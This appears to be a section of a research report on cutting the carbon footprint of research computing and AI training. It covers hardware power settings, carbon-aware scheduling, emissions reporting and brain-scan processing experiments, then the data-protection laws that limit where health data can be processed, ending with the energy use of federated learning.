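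These break-evens apply only if someone has to provide more hardware to make up for the lost speed. That is a reasonable assumption for a machine that is over 90% busy, as ARCHER2 was, if the work that no longer fits goes to another computer. If researchers do less computing instead, the hardware's emissions stay the same and the electricity saving is a real reduction.

Jackson and Turner (2022), in *The risk of unintended consequences*, had expected typical slowdowns of only 1–5%, but some users noticed larger ones. In *Change CPU frequency on ARCHER2*, a thread on a climate-modelling help forum, Seb reported that his model runs were taking about 25% longer. He suspected the new default CPU frequency and asked how to undo the change.

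Most jobs must have stayed at the lower setting, though, because the saving lasted. *ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report* (Barrass, Beech-Brandt and colleagues, 2026) gives an average power of 2.53 MW for the first quarter of 2026, more than three years later. Barrass and colleagues also estimate from test programs that research output per kilowatt-hour rose by 15%. With 21% less power, this implies that total output fell by about 9%. Energy use per unit of research therefore fell by about 13%, which is still a lot for two changes of settings.

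### Power limits on GPUs

The equivalent setting for AI training is a limit on each GPU's power, which an administrator can set with a single command. *Great Power, Great Responsibility* (2022) tested this by training BERT on GPUs with a normal maximum of 250 W. A 150 W limit cut energy use by an average of 13.7% and lengthened training by 6.8%. A 200 W limit hardly affected the training time but saved less energy.

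Other tests found that a moderate power limit saves energy with little loss of speed. *Benchmarking Resource Usage for Efficient Distributed Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a 200 W limit saved energy without slowing training, while a 100 W limit slowed it badly. The slowdown was smaller when training used more GPUs, possibly because each one was less busy. *Sustainable Supercomputing for AI* (2024) found considerable energy savings for a language model, an image model, a model of molecules, and other networks, with little or no loss of speed at the best setting.

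Applying the BERT result to the 64-GPU run from the worked example gives a rough estimate of what a service could save. The ten-day run would take about 16 hours longer. If the 13.7% saving covers only the GPUs, and the rest of each server draws its usual power during the extra hours, the whole job would use 7.6% less electricity, a saving of about 1,390 kWh. That would avoid 970 kg of emissions on the 700 g/kWh grid and 270 kg on the 193 g/kWh grid. On the 16 g/kWh grid it would avoid 22 kg, which is less than the 24 kg of extra embodied emissions (at the Kuma cluster's rate).

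The extra 1,040 GPU-hours would be worth about $2,500 at the rental price used earlier, far more than the electricity saved. A commercial operator whose GPUs are fully booked would probably refuse the 150 W limit but might accept one around 200 W.

A power limit that saves energy on one kind of work can waste it on another. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) tested language-model inference on Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100. With one request at a time, the cards drew about 420 W and a 400 W limit made no difference to speed. At 300 W, output slowed by a factor of 3.1 and each token took 2.5 times as much energy. But when four requests arrived every second, 300 W was the most efficient setting, using about 4% less energy per token than 400 W. *Environmental Impact of Hardware Usage and Replacement Practices in Local AI Training* (2026), which tests several generations of GPU,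 also finds that the effect on efficiency depends on how busy the GPU is. A service should therefore test its users' jobs before it sets a default limit, and let users override it.

Software can also adjust the limits automatically. HLRS, the supercomputing centre in Stuttgart, and the manufacturer HPE installed such a system on a machine called Hawk in February 2024. HLRS's *Dynamic Power Capping Enables Better Energy Efficiency in HPC* explains that the system keeps the whole machine within a power limit and divides the power between programs that need fast processors and programs that mostly wait for memory. EPCC was testing similar software, PowerSched, on ARCHER2 in early 2026.

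### Running jobs at cleaner hours

A service can also change when jobs run. The Climate-Aware Task Scheduler is a free program for this, unrelated to Chen and Zong's simulator, which has the same initials. A user enters how long a job should take, and the program uses the official two-day forecast of Britain's carbon intensity to pick the start time with the lowest expected average.

Souter, Lannelongue and colleagues (2024) reported in *Ten recommendations for reducing the carbon footprint of research computing* that the carbon intensity of British electricity peaked on weekdays at around 7:30–8 am and 6:30–7:30 pm, and was lower overnight and at weekends. In data for January to October 2023, it fell by up to 36.8% from the peak to the lowest point of the day.

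A short job could save at most that percentage on an average day, and only if it would otherwise have run at the peak. The percentage is based on averages for each day of the week, so the swing on a particular date could be larger or smaller. Longer jobs save less, as they did in the simulations.

Moving jobs to lower-carbon hours may save nothing on a busy cluster. ARCHER2 was 94% busy in early 2026. If one researcher moved a job from 7 pm to 3 am, the scheduler would usually give the free nodes to another researcher's job at 7 pm. The first researcher's calculated footprint would fall and the second's would rise, but the machine would use the same electricity at the same hours. Leaving the nodes empty until 3 am would lose computing time and save less than it seems, because an idle ARCHER2 node drew about half as much power as a busy one.

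The service can avoid this problem by adjusting a power limit for the whole machine. The Carpentries Incubator lesson suggests lowering the limit when the grid's carbon intensity is high and raising it when it is low, with software like PowerSched to divide the power among jobs. Every node would stay in use, but more of the work would happen when the grid is cleaner.

### Sizing jobs and reporting their emissions

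Users have to request nodes and memory before a job starts, and many guess how much they need. Support staff can help them run a short test first. In the lesson's example with GROMACS, a program that simulates molecules, three nodes at 2.0 GHz used the least electricity, 0.0438 kWh. Four nodes at a higher frequency used 17% more but finished in 93 seconds instead of 155.

The option that uses the least electricity doesn't always have the smallest footprint, however. A single node at the higher frequency used 0.0464 kWh and took 288 seconds, far fewer node-hours than three nodes running at the lower frequency for 155 seconds. With embodied emissions of 23 g per node-hour and a grid at 35 g/kWh, the single node's footprint is 3.5 g, compared with 4.5 g for the three slower nodes. The three slower nodes have the smaller footprint only when the grid is above about 435 g/kWh. Advice on job sizes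 therefore needs to account for the local grid and how long the user can wait.

ARCHER2 had a command that reported the emissions of finished jobs. It took the energy recorded by the nodes, added 15% for the network, storage and other equipment and then 10% for cooling and power delivery, and multiplied the result by southern Scotland's carbon intensity when the job started. Using the intensity at the start is simple, but the estimate can be quite wrong for a job that runs for a day.

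Many clusters do not record how much energy each job uses. GA4HPC, a version of the Green Algorithms calculator for HPC services, estimates it from the scheduler's logs, which already contain each job's running time, processor use and memory. Users do not have to do anything or change their software.

Logs also avoid a problem described in *Measuring and reducing the carbon footprint of fMRI preprocessing in fMRIPrep* (Souter, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had planned to use CodeCarbon on the University of Sussex's cluster, but it counted the whole node's processor energy, so their estimates rose and fell with other people's jobs. They switched to a method similar to GA4HPC's. However, log-based estimates rely on thermal design power, which can be far from the actual power draw.

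It is still uncertain whether such reports change what people do. Lannelongue's *Green Algorithms, Green DiSC and GREENER principles* describes a trial, E-SCOUT, that will test this at several research centres. His group has also released an early version of a dashboard that shows energy use and emissions for each user, group and department.

### Testing advice on brain scans

Reports are more useful if users know which changes would lower the figure without spoiling their results. The Sussex experiment measured how changes affected both the figure and the results. It used fMRIPrep, a popular program that cleans and aligns functional MRI scans, which record brain activity, before analysis. fMRIPrep performs many steps by default, and users often leave them all on.

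Souter, Bhagwat and colleagues registered their plan in advance and ran eight versions of the process on the same scans, taken while 257 people pressed buttons or held back from pressing them. For each version, they estimated emissions and measured how clearly the expected activity showed up in two brain regions and how much the processing blurred the images. The table compares five versions with the standard one.

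| Change | Emissions | Effect on detected brain activity |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the 3D model of the brain's surface | −48% | No significant change |
| Use the quick mode meant for testing | −44% | 10% weaker in one region |
| Use the low-memory mode | −6% | None, since the output was identical |
| Add a correction for image distortion | +22% | 28% and 19% weaker |
| Double the resolution from 2 mm to 1 mm | +70% | No significant change |

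Energy use changed by the same percentages, because the experiment used one carbon intensity throughout. Skipping the surface model nearly halved emissions, and the images were very slightly less blurred. The distortion correction, which users add to improve their data, increased emissions and made the results worse.

The finding about the surface model applies only to researchers who don't need one. Even for them, the change may have a drawback, since the maps of brain areas with significant activity became somewhat smaller. The experiment also covers only one short task and one version of the software, and its energy figures are estimates.

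In a follow-up, *Comparing the carbon footprint of fMRI data processing and analysis approaches*, Souter, Racey and colleagues (2025) compared whole programs. fMRIPrep emitted 30 times as much carbon as FSL and 23 times as much as SPM, two older packages, even with the surface model switched off. It was slightly better at detecting brain activity overall, though not in every region. Whether that improvement justifies the extra emissions depends on the study, but the choice of program affects emissions more than any of the settings.

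Processing all 257 people's scans with the standard settings emitted 7.5 kg, and storing the resulting 1.4 terabytes for a year would emit an estimated 14 kg. Up to 96% of those files are unnecessary for most users. Deleting them and skipping the surface model would cut the first year's total by 79%. An HPC service can help by warning users and then deleting temporary files automatically.

### Who researchers think is responsible

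Samuel (2024), in *Responsibility for the Environmental Impact of Data-Intensive Research*, interviewed 26 British researchers who use large datasets or AI to study health. Most thought it was part of their job to consider the environmental effects of their computing. Five disagreed, at least about energy. Some of them thought innovative work justified its energy use, and others thought their own use was too small to matter compared with industries such as Bitcoin.

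Those who accepted responsibility mostly had no idea what to do about it. They had no say in how their university, a data manager or a cloud company ran the computers. One complained that after submitting a job "there is absolutely no feedback". Another said that free computing made people think less about whether they needed to run something.

Most of the interviewees wanted universities, funders or journals to set binding rules, including rules for researchers like themselves. They suggested that papers should report energy use and that grant applications should forecast environmental harm. Samuel invited 145 people, and those who agreed to talk were probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues, so the interviews don't measure how widely researchers share these views.

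A few had already changed their habits. One told students to check the data before starting long jobs. Another published trained models so that other groups could build on them instead of training their own. On the 193 g/kWh grid, each group that reuses a model instead of repeating the 64-GPU run avoids about 3,560 kg of operational emissions. If the group would never have trained such a model, sharing it saves nothing and may lead to more computing. HPC services can make reuse easier by keeping common models on the cluster, although a model trained in a secure research environment may need approval before leaving.

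### Principles, certificates and training

The GREENER principles are aims for sustainable computing in science. The letters stand for governance, responsibility, estimation, energy and embodied impacts, new collaborations, education and research. Under these principles, institutions should lead, researchers should measure their footprints, and everyone should consider hardware as well as electricity. The principles don't specify how much anyone should cut their footprint.

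Green DiSC is a free certification scheme that turns similar aims into separate lists of criteria for research groups and for the services that run their computers. Applicants review each other's evidence, which keeps the scheme cheap and spreads good ideas, though they may be lenient. There are three application rounds a year.

Lannelongue's evidence does not yet show that either lowers emissions, and it includes no figures from before and after adoption. A certificate can confirm that a group measures its footprint and has a plan, but the group's emissions may still rise if it does more computing. Groups that apply are also likely to be keen to cut their footprint already. A fair test would compare them with similar groups that joined later, and measure both total emissions and emissions per result.

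Training has the same gap. EPCC's *Improving carbon awareness around HPC services* (2025) describes the course behind the Carpentries Incubator lesson, which is for funders and support staff as well as researchers. It teaches them to divide a job's whole footprint by its useful output, such as nanoseconds of simulation or the number of compounds modelled. This makes it harder to mistake a slower machine for a greener one. EPCC had taught the course twice by August 2025 and received excellent feedback, but feedback does not measure emissions. The lesson's figure of 60 kg saved per participant is illustrative and assumes that half of participants cut their work emissions by 2%.

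### Carbon budgets for users

Computing services could go further and limit how much carbon each user's jobs can emit. In their ten recommendations, Souter, Lannelongue and colleagues suggest that institutions could combine such carbon budgets with carbon-aware scheduling, though they admit that users might object. Where computing is free, researchers lack a reason to skip unnecessary steps, and a budget would give them one.

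However, many HPC services already ration node-hours, so a carbon budget might add little. If ARCHER2 had counted its electricity as zero-carbon, every node-hour would have had the same 23 g footprint, and a carbon budget would have worked exactly like a node-hour allowance. Even at 30 g/kWh, electricity would have added only about 16 g to each node-hour. A carbon budget would make more difference on a dirtier grid, where a node-hour allowance can discourage people from saving energy. For example, a LAMMPS user who accepts the lower frequency needs 35% more node-hours for the same simulation.

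Making carbon budgets fair is harder. Most researchers can't choose their university's electricity grid, so equal budgets would allow very unequal amounts of research. Energy estimates can also be wrong by 40%, which is tolerable in a report but not in a limit that might stop someone's project.

Samuel's criticism of rules for individuals applies here too. Such rules can shift blame from institutions to researchers, who may then follow them and think no further. A fixed limit doesn't account for the purpose of the research. If it covers only energy, it also leaves out how many computers a group buys.

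Users may find rewards easier to accept. The Carpentries Incubator lesson mentions a pilot on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, in which users start with tokens and lose them for running jobs inefficiently. Those who waste least get priority in a later period, and nobody has to stop work.

Budgets and rewards for individual users do not reduce total emissions if other users' jobs fill the computing time that careful users free up. To reduce the total, the university would have to set a budget for the whole service and include the emissions from making its next machine.

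## What the law allows when data are sensitive

Researchers who want to process patient records where the grid is cleaner often hear that the data cannot leave the building or the country. Any of four barriers could be the reason, and a different person or organisation could lift each one.

| Barrier | Example | Who could lift it |
|---|---|---|
| A law that fixes where data may be held | China's ban on storing patient records on servers abroad | Legislators |
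| A law that sets conditions on transfers | EU rules on sending personal data to the United States | The institution, by meeting the conditions |
| A contract or ethics approval | UK Biobank's requirement to use its own computing platform | The data's custodian or the ethics committee |
| The institution's own caution | A hospital policy against any outside computing | The institution |

### Moving data within Europe

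Article 1(3) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, forbids restricting the movement of personal data within the Union for reasons of data protection. The GDPR also applies in Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which form the European Economic Area (EEA) with the 27 EU countries. As far as the GDPR is concerned, a hospital in Germany can use a computer in Sweden on the same terms as one in Germany.

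Those terms require the hospital to have a legal ground for using health data in research, keep the data secure and usually assess the risks in writing. If another organisation runs the computer, a contract must bind it to follow the hospital's instructions. None of these requirements becomes harder to meet when the data cross a border inside the EEA, which has some of the world's cleanest electricity grids.

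### Sending data outside the EEA

The simplest way to send personal data outside the EEA is under an adequacy decision. In such a decision, the European Commission finds that a country, or part of its economy, protects personal data to a standard "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, as Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge* explains. Data can then be sent there without further authorisation. Britain, Switzerland and Japan have adequacy decisions, as does Uruguay, whose grid is mostly renewable. Canada's covers only commercial organisations.

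Without such a decision, the sender and recipient usually sign standard contractual clauses, a text drafted by the Commission that commits the recipient to European levels of protection. A contract cannot bind a foreign government, however. In 2020, in a case brought by the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems and known as Schrems II, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the adequacy decision then in force for the United States because of American surveillance law. It upheld standard contracts but made senders responsible for checking that they work:

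1. The sender examines whether the destination's laws would stop the recipient from keeping its promises.
2. If they would, the sender adds safeguards, such as encryption with keys that stay in Europe.
3. If no safeguard is good enough, the sender must not transfer the data.

Encryption works well for a backup that nobody abroad needs to read. It helps much less with AI training, because the chips normally have to process decrypted data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, could not identify an effective technical safeguard for cases where a cloud provider needs readable data in a country whose authorities have excessive powers.

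The GDPR also has narrow exceptions, including one for transfers that people explicitly consent to after being told of the risks. A small new trial could ask its participants for this consent, but doing so would be impractical for a hospital with scans from 50,000 former patients.

### Transfers to the United States in late 2026

European organisations can currently send personal data to American companies that have joined the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, which has had an adequacy decision since 2023. The framework had more than 3,700 participants in November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026). Most American universities cannot join, because the framework is open only to organisations that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or the transport department regulates, and the FTC has little authority over non-profits.

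The framework's future is uncertain. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss FTC commissioners without cause. EU law requires independent oversight of data protection, and the adequacy decision relies on the FTC to provide it. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), by noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded, counts 259 references to the FTC in the adequacy decision and calls for an orderly withdrawal. A more restrained letter from the European Data Protection Board's chair (Talus, 2026, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*) notes that the adequacy decision expressly mentions the commissioners' protection from dismissal, and asks the Commission to assess whether the ruling affects how the decision works.

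Officials on both sides told a conference in November that the framework was sound. Alex Greenstein, who directs it at the US Department of Commerce, argued that the FTC can still enforce companies' promises and that few complaints would reach it. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said the matter was under "ongoing assessment". Both officials run the framework they were defending, but their view prevails until the Commission or a court changes the decision.

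The Court of Justice is also considering an older challenge by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament. He asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, objecting to bulk data collection by American intelligence agencies and to the court meant to hear Europeans' complaints about it. The General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025, and he appealed on 31 October 2025 (CJEU). Schrems was drafting a further challenge in August 2026.

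Klingvall emphasised that *Trump v. Slaughter* does not affect standard contracts, which is right as far as the FTC is concerned, because other institutions enforce them. But anyone using a standard contract still has to assess American surveillance law, and the safeguards against surveillance rest on an executive order by former President Biden (Verfassungsblog, 2026). A president could revoke the order at any time, which would weaken both standard contracts and the framework.

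### Stricter rules in Germany and France

Under Section 393 of the fifth book of Germany's Social Code, hospitals, doctors, health insurers and the companies that process data for them may process health data in the cloud only in Germany, elsewhere in the EEA, in Switzerland, or in a country with an adequacy decision. Inside Privacy's *Germany enacts stricter requirements for the processing of health data*, a law firm's commentary, points out that standard contracts are not enough, although the GDPR accepts them.

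The organisation processing the data must also have an establishment in Germany. A German hospital therefore cannot use a Swedish cloud company without a German branch, no matter how clean its electricity or how good its security.

The provider must also have an auditor's report, called an attestation, showing that it meets C5, a catalogue of security criteria from Germany's federal cybersecurity office. According to KPMG's *C5-Gleichwertigkeitsverordnung* (2025), the law has required a Type 2 attestation since July 2025. A Type 1 audit checks that security controls are suitably designed, while a Type 2 audit also tests whether they worked over a period of months. Large cloud companies can spread the expense of an audit over many customers, but a university cluster would rarely have a reason to pay for it.

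BDPK (2026), the association of Germany's private hospitals, argues that Section 393 is incompatible with EU law. It says that the section goes beyond the GDPR without a valid basis, and that requiring an establishment in Germany, rather than anywhere in the EU, breaches the EU's fundamental freedoms. It wants parliament to accept standard contracts and an establishment in any EU country, possibly through a digital health bill that was before parliament in June 2026. Its members want to use American AI models, so it has an interest in looser rules.

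The association's objection to the requirement for a German establishment is stronger than its objection to the limits on transfers. Article 9(4) of the GDPR lets member states add conditions for health data, and the EU's newer law on health data expressly treats that article as a basis for national limits on transfers outside the Union. A requirement that burdens a Swedish provider inside the single market is much harder to reconcile with Article 1(3) of the GDPR. A consultant quoted in heise online's *Consultants* considers the German rules inapplicable, but he expects that a company that ignored them would end up before the Court of Justice, a risk few hospitals will want to take.

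France requires companies that host health data for others to hold an HDS certificate. Since May 2026, all certified hosts have had to store the data within the EEA. Staff outside the EEA may still access the data remotely if the host discloses this and follows the GDPR's transfer rules. A French hospital can therefore use a certified host in Sweden.

"Sovereign cloud" rules instead concern who controls the provider. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can order a US company to hand over data it controls, even if the servers are in Europe. SecNumCloud, a label from France's cybersecurity agency, is designed to prevent this. It requires the provider to have its headquarters in the EU and limits non-EU shareholders to 24% individually and 39% together. HDS does not require SecNumCloud, but a French law of 2024 requires state bodies that keep particularly sensitive data on commercial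 clouds to choose ones with this kind of protection, with some exemptions.

Sovereignty rules restrict the choice of provider more than the choice of location. Most SecNumCloud providers operate in France, where electricity is mostly nuclear, so French institutions that use them forgo little of the possible carbon savings. A German hospital that accepts only German-owned clouds with German sites forgoes much more.

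### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space regulation, which the EU adopted in February 2025, will govern how researchers reuse health data held by others. It creates public bodies that decide on applications and issue permits. Its rules on research and other secondary uses mostly apply from 26 March 2029, but those for some categories of data, including genetic data, apply from March 2031.

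Under Article 73, a permit will let a researcher use the records only inside a secure processing environment, a controlled system that admits only the people named in the permit and logs what they do. It will not entitle the researcher to a copy of the records. The body must check each download to ensure that it contains no personal data. This check could affect trained models as well as tables of results, because a model can memorise details of the records it learned from.

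Article 87 requires these bodies to store and process personal health data in the Union or in a country with an adequacy decision. It does not require them to do so in their own country, so Germany's body could in principle put its environment in Sweden if German law allowed it. The Commission may provide a shared environment for data from more than one country when national contact points ask for one.

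Whoever buys the environment, rather than the researcher, therefore chooses the grid. Permits can last ten years and be extended once by up to ten more, so a poor choice of site could last a long time. The Commission must set technical requirements by March 2027, including which tools users will have. If an environment lacks modern accelerators, researchers could be forced to train models slowly on unsuitable hardware, because they cannot take the data elsewhere.

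The regulation treats data used in patients' care separately. Article 86 allows national laws to require storage of such data within the Union.

### The United States and China

The main American health privacy law, HIPAA, requires safeguards for patient information and limits its use and disclosure without the patient's authorisation, as Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) outline in *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*. It does not require the information to be kept in a particular place. The US health department's guidance permits cloud storage abroad if the hospital has the required contract with the cloud provider and considers the location in its risk analysis. So an American hospital could train a model in Montréal without breaching HIPAA.

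Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has restricted access to bulk sensitive data about Americans by six "countries of concern": China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It covers health data on more than 10,000 people and human genomic data on more than 100, even if the data are encrypted or stripped of names. It prohibits selling such data to buyers in those countries. Cloud providers there may handle bulk health records only under strict security requirements, and generally may not have access to bulk genomic data. Some federally funded research is exempt.

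The rule restricts recipients based on their ownership as well as their location. A cloud company in Norway counts as a restricted recipient if a Chinese company owns half of it. Otherwise, American institutions may use clean grids in Canada or the Nordic countries under the rule, though anyone selling data there must forbid its resale to the six countries.

China has much stricter rules on where data are stored. Health ministry measures from 2014 bar medical institutions from storing population health information on servers abroad. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 requires operators of critical infrastructure, and others that handle large volumes of personal information, to store that information in China. Rules from 2024 require an organisation to pass a government security assessment before it sends sensitive information on 10,000 or more people abroad in a year. Separate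 rules restrict the export of genetic material and genetic data.

A Chinese hospital cannot realistically use a data centre in Quebec, but China is large enough that even a strict localisation law leaves some choice of location. If its contracts and local rules permit, a hospital in a coal-heavy province could use a data centre in Yunnan, which has abundant hydropower.

### Contracts, ethics approvals and secure research environments

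A transfer that the law permits may still breach an agreement. Some American states' contracts for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, forbid contractors from sending data abroad, although HIPAA does not. Patients may also have signed consent forms under which their scans must stay at the hospital. An ethics committee can approve different wording for future patients, but changing the terms for earlier patients may require asking them for consent again.

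Custodians of large datasets increasingly keep the data in one place and have researchers analyse them there. UK Biobank, which holds the records analysed in the genome study described earlier, used to send copies to approved teams around the world. It now requires most of them to work on its Research Analysis Platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud in London. Researchers log in remotely, choose from the machines on offer and pay for what they use. They may export results such as summary statistics, but not participants' records.

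Everyone who uses the platform has to compute in Britain. That moves an Australian team's work to a much cleaner grid than its own, but a Norwegian team's work to a dirtier one. Both teams can still choose efficient machines and software, and they avoid storing duplicate copies of a very large dataset.

Scotland's National Safe Haven, through which researchers use health service records, is on a cleaner grid. EPCC hosts it near Edinburgh, where it also hosted ARCHER2. But researchers cannot choose the Scottish site for data held in London, because each environment has its own datasets, approvals and staff. The best time to consider carbon is when a custodian decides where to build an environment.

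### A German hospital with four places to train

Suppose a German hospital wants to train a model on its patients' scans and is considering commercial clouds in Sweden, Norway, Quebec and the United States.

Some requirements are the same everywhere. The hospital needs a legal ground. Germany's Health Data Use Act of 2024 may provide one, since it lets hospitals reuse their own treatment data for research. The act generally forbids passing identifiable data to third parties, but under the GDPR a cloud company that only follows the hospital's instructions is not a third party. The hospital also has to check its state's hospital law, its ethics approval and any promises to patients. All four providers need a German establishment and a C5 attestation that covers the service.

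| Destination | GDPR | Section 393 | Further points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | No transfer outside the EEA | Location allowed | Provider's staff elsewhere may have access |
| Norway | No transfer outside the EEA | Location allowed | Same as for Sweden |
| Quebec | Adequacy decision, if the recipient is a commercial organisation it covers | Location probably allowed for such a recipient | A university or public hospital would usually fall outside the decision |
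| United States | Adequacy decision, if the provider has joined the framework | Location allowed for such a provider | Standard contracts would not rescue the project if the framework fell |

Norway and Sweden are equivalent for this purpose, even though Norway is outside the EU. In both countries, the hospital should check who can reach the data remotely. If an engineer in India can open the files while fixing a fault, that access can count as a transfer even though the servers stay in Sweden. BDPK reports that some people read Section 393 as ruling out any provider whose data could even theoretically be accessed from a country without an adequacy decision. On that reading, many large clouds would be unusable even at their German sites.

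Quebec has very clean electricity, but whether the hospital can send scans there depends on who receives them. The EU's adequacy decision for Canada covers only recipients subject to the federal privacy law for businesses. Quebec has its own law for companies within the province, but the federal law generally governs commercial data flows across borders, so a cloud company's Montréal site should qualify, though a Montréal university laboratory probably would not. The GDPR would allow the hospital to use a standard contract with the laboratory, but Section 393 would not if the laboratory's computers count as a cloud service. Quebec's law also requires companies to assess privacy risks before sending personal information out of the province, which could apply when the scans go back to Germany.

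HIPAA would not normally apply to the German scans in the United States, because the hospital is not an American healthcare provider. The Justice Department's rule would not apply either, because it protects data about Americans. The difficulty is that the Court of Justice could annul the European framework. The hospital would then immediately lose its legal basis under Section 393, and would have to stop processing the data and retrieve or delete it. This risk is lower for a ten-day training run than for a diagnostic service that has to operate for years.

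The law is less clear for a university supercomputer in Sweden than for a commercial cloud there. Section 393 applies only to cloud computing, which German law defines as on-demand remote access to a scalable and elastic pool of shared computing resources. A fixed cluster where jobs queue for days may fall outside that definition and so need neither C5 nor a German branch, but this will remain uncertain until a regulator or court decides. If Swedish researchers join the project instead of only providing the machine, they may also need approval from Sweden's ethics authority.

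The countries where it is legally easiest to send sensitive data are also among those with the cleanest electricity. On Sweden's grid, the electricity for a training run would emit about a twentieth as much carbon as in an average large American data centre. A German hospital therefore rarely has to overcome legal limits on data transfers to find clean power. Its main legal problem is finding a suitable provider with a German branch and the right attestation.

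If the hospital wanted to add other hospitals' scans through the European Health Data Space after 2029, it could no longer choose where to train, because it would have to use the access body's secure environment.

### The case for keeping data local

Medical data are hard to make anonymous. An MRI scan of the brain also captures the shape of the face, and researchers at the Mayo Clinic in the United States used face-recognition software to match most of a group of volunteers to their scans. A patient whose scan is leaked cannot change their face as they would a password. Each additional site that handles the data adds people and systems that could leak them.

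Location also determines which courts and regulators can help. According to noyb, the EU restricts data exports because companies could otherwise escape its privacy rules by sending data abroad. The Court of Justice has annulled two previous data-transfer arrangements with the United States over concerns about American surveillance. In 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for continuing to send Europeans' data to the United States under standard contracts.

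Germany's federal health ministry justified the tighter rules for health providers partly by the increased risk of cyberattacks since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Research also depends on patients' trust, because under the European Health Data Space they will be able to opt out of secondary use of their data without giving a reason. A scandal over data sent abroad could persuade many to do so.

These are good reasons to keep European health data under European law, but much weaker reasons to keep it on a single hospital's premises. A Swedish data centre is also subject to the GDPR, and a professionally run one may well be more secure than a small hospital's server room, as BDPK argues.

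### When caution goes further than the law

Evidence that institutions are too cautious comes mostly from organisations that want looser rules. BVMed's *C5-Testat § 393 SGB V Cloud-Einsatz im Gesundheitswesen*, from Germany's medical technology association, gives the example of a diabetes system whose sensor and insulin pump work with a cloud platform. Some health insurers ask for C5 attestations for the app and the transmitter as well as the platform, because these are inseparable from the cloud service. This suggests that when rules are unclear, contracts extend them to products they may not cover, but it does not show how often that happens or how many hospitals refuse computing abroad that the law would allow.

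Still, excessive caution would be unsurprising, because serious breaches of the GDPR can bring fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, and a data-protection officer gets no credit for lower emissions. The carbon saved by moving one job is also worth little compared with the cost of the legal work. Moving the 64-GPU run from the 193 g/kWh grid to Sweden would save about 3.3 tonnes, worth €230 at the €70 carbon price used earlier, which might pay for an hour of a lawyer's time.

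The legal work is more worthwhile if a hospital or university does it once for many projects. It could approve a provider in a low-carbon EEA country, agree a standard contract and ask ethics committees to accept that location in future applications. When someone objects to a move, the institution can also ask which law, contract clause or approval forbids it. If nobody can name one, the barrier is the institution's own policy, which it can change.

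### Reading environmental interests into the GDPR

The GDPR has no environmental criteria, but Hacker (2023), a law professor, argues in *Sustainable AI Regulation* that judges and regulators could still take environmental harm into account when applying it. One of the GDPR's legal grounds allows an organisation to process personal data for its legitimate interests, unless the rights of the people concerned outweigh them. Hacker points out that other people's interests can already count in favour of processing, and argues that these interests, including everyone's interest in a stable climate, should also be able to count against it. Training a large model purely for entertainment would then need a stronger justification than training one for medical research.

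Hacker's reading can also limit privacy rights. He imagines a cancer-detection model trained on supposedly anonymous medical records. New techniques make it possible to identify a woman in the data, and she asks for her data to be erased, which might mean retraining the model. Hacker would weigh her right to erasure against the emissions from retraining.

The GDPR's written exceptions to erasure do not clearly cover this case. One protects research that erasure would seriously impair, but removing a single patient's records rarely harms a model. Hacker therefore proposes an unwritten exception, based partly on the Court of Justice's practice of balancing competing rights. This is a bold step, because the legislators' list of exceptions does not include climate protection. He acknowledges that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights treats environmental protection as a principle and not an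 individual right.

Hacker's argument would do little to help the German hospital. Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests for their official tasks, and health data need a further legal ground, which does not include the balancing test used for legitimate interests. The rules on transfers do not take carbon savings into account either, because clean electricity has no bearing on whether a country's data protection is essentially equivalent to the EU's. But where several sites are lawful, the GDPR does not stop the hospital from choosing the one with the lowest emissions.

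## Computing on data that must stay where they are: experiments

When patient records have to stay in a hospital, researchers can train the model there. In federated learning, several sites train one model by exchanging model updates instead of data. Each site does its share of the training on its own hardware, with electricity from its local grid, so the researchers have little choice of chip or location.

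### One round and its energy use

A server coordinates the training, which takes many rounds. A typical round has four steps:

1. The server sends the current model to the participating sites.
2. Each site trains its copy on local data, often for one to five passes.
3. Each site returns its updated model.
4. Once the slowest site has finished, the server averages the updates, giving more weight to sites with more data.

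Mehboob and Zink (2026), in *PowerScale*, divide the energy a site uses in each round into computing, communication and waiting. On identical hardware, the computing in federated training uses about as much energy as central training would for the same number of passes through the pooled data. Federated training also uses energy for communication and waiting, and often needs more passes to reach the same accuracy.

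The amount of data sent depends on the size of the model and the number of rounds. *Federated Transformer-GNN for Privacy-Preserving Brain Tumor Localization with Modality-Level Explainability* (2026) simulates four hospitals training a model with 15 million parameters, which makes each update about 60 MB. Over 600 rounds, each hospital would upload 36 GB and download another 36 GB. *Holistic analysis on the sustainability of Federated Learning lifecycle* (Cao, 2023) lists estimates of 0.001 and 0.06 kWh for sending a gigabyte over a network, so the 72 GB would use between 0.07 and 4.3 kWh. A language model with seven billion parameters would have updates of 14 GB, more than 200 times as large.

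Central training also creates traffic, because the hospitals have to upload their data. In this example, federation reduces traffic only if each hospital holds more than 72 GB. *An Energy and Carbon Footprint Analysis of Distributed and Federated Learning* (Savazzi, Rampa and colleagues, 2022) includes this balance between model size and data size in an early energy model for low-power wireless devices.

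GPUs waiting for other sites draw roughly 25–35% of their peak power, according to Mehboob and Zink. Wright, Day and colleagues (2026), in *Placing the Control Plane*, measured the waiting time in a federation of three British supercomputers. Two provided GPUs and the third a node with only ordinary processors. In each round, the GPU nodes finished training in seconds and then waited about nine minutes for the third machine, so they were idle for nearly 90% of the run. If a GPU trained at full power for five seconds and waited nine minutes at 30%, waiting would use over 30 times as much energy as training.

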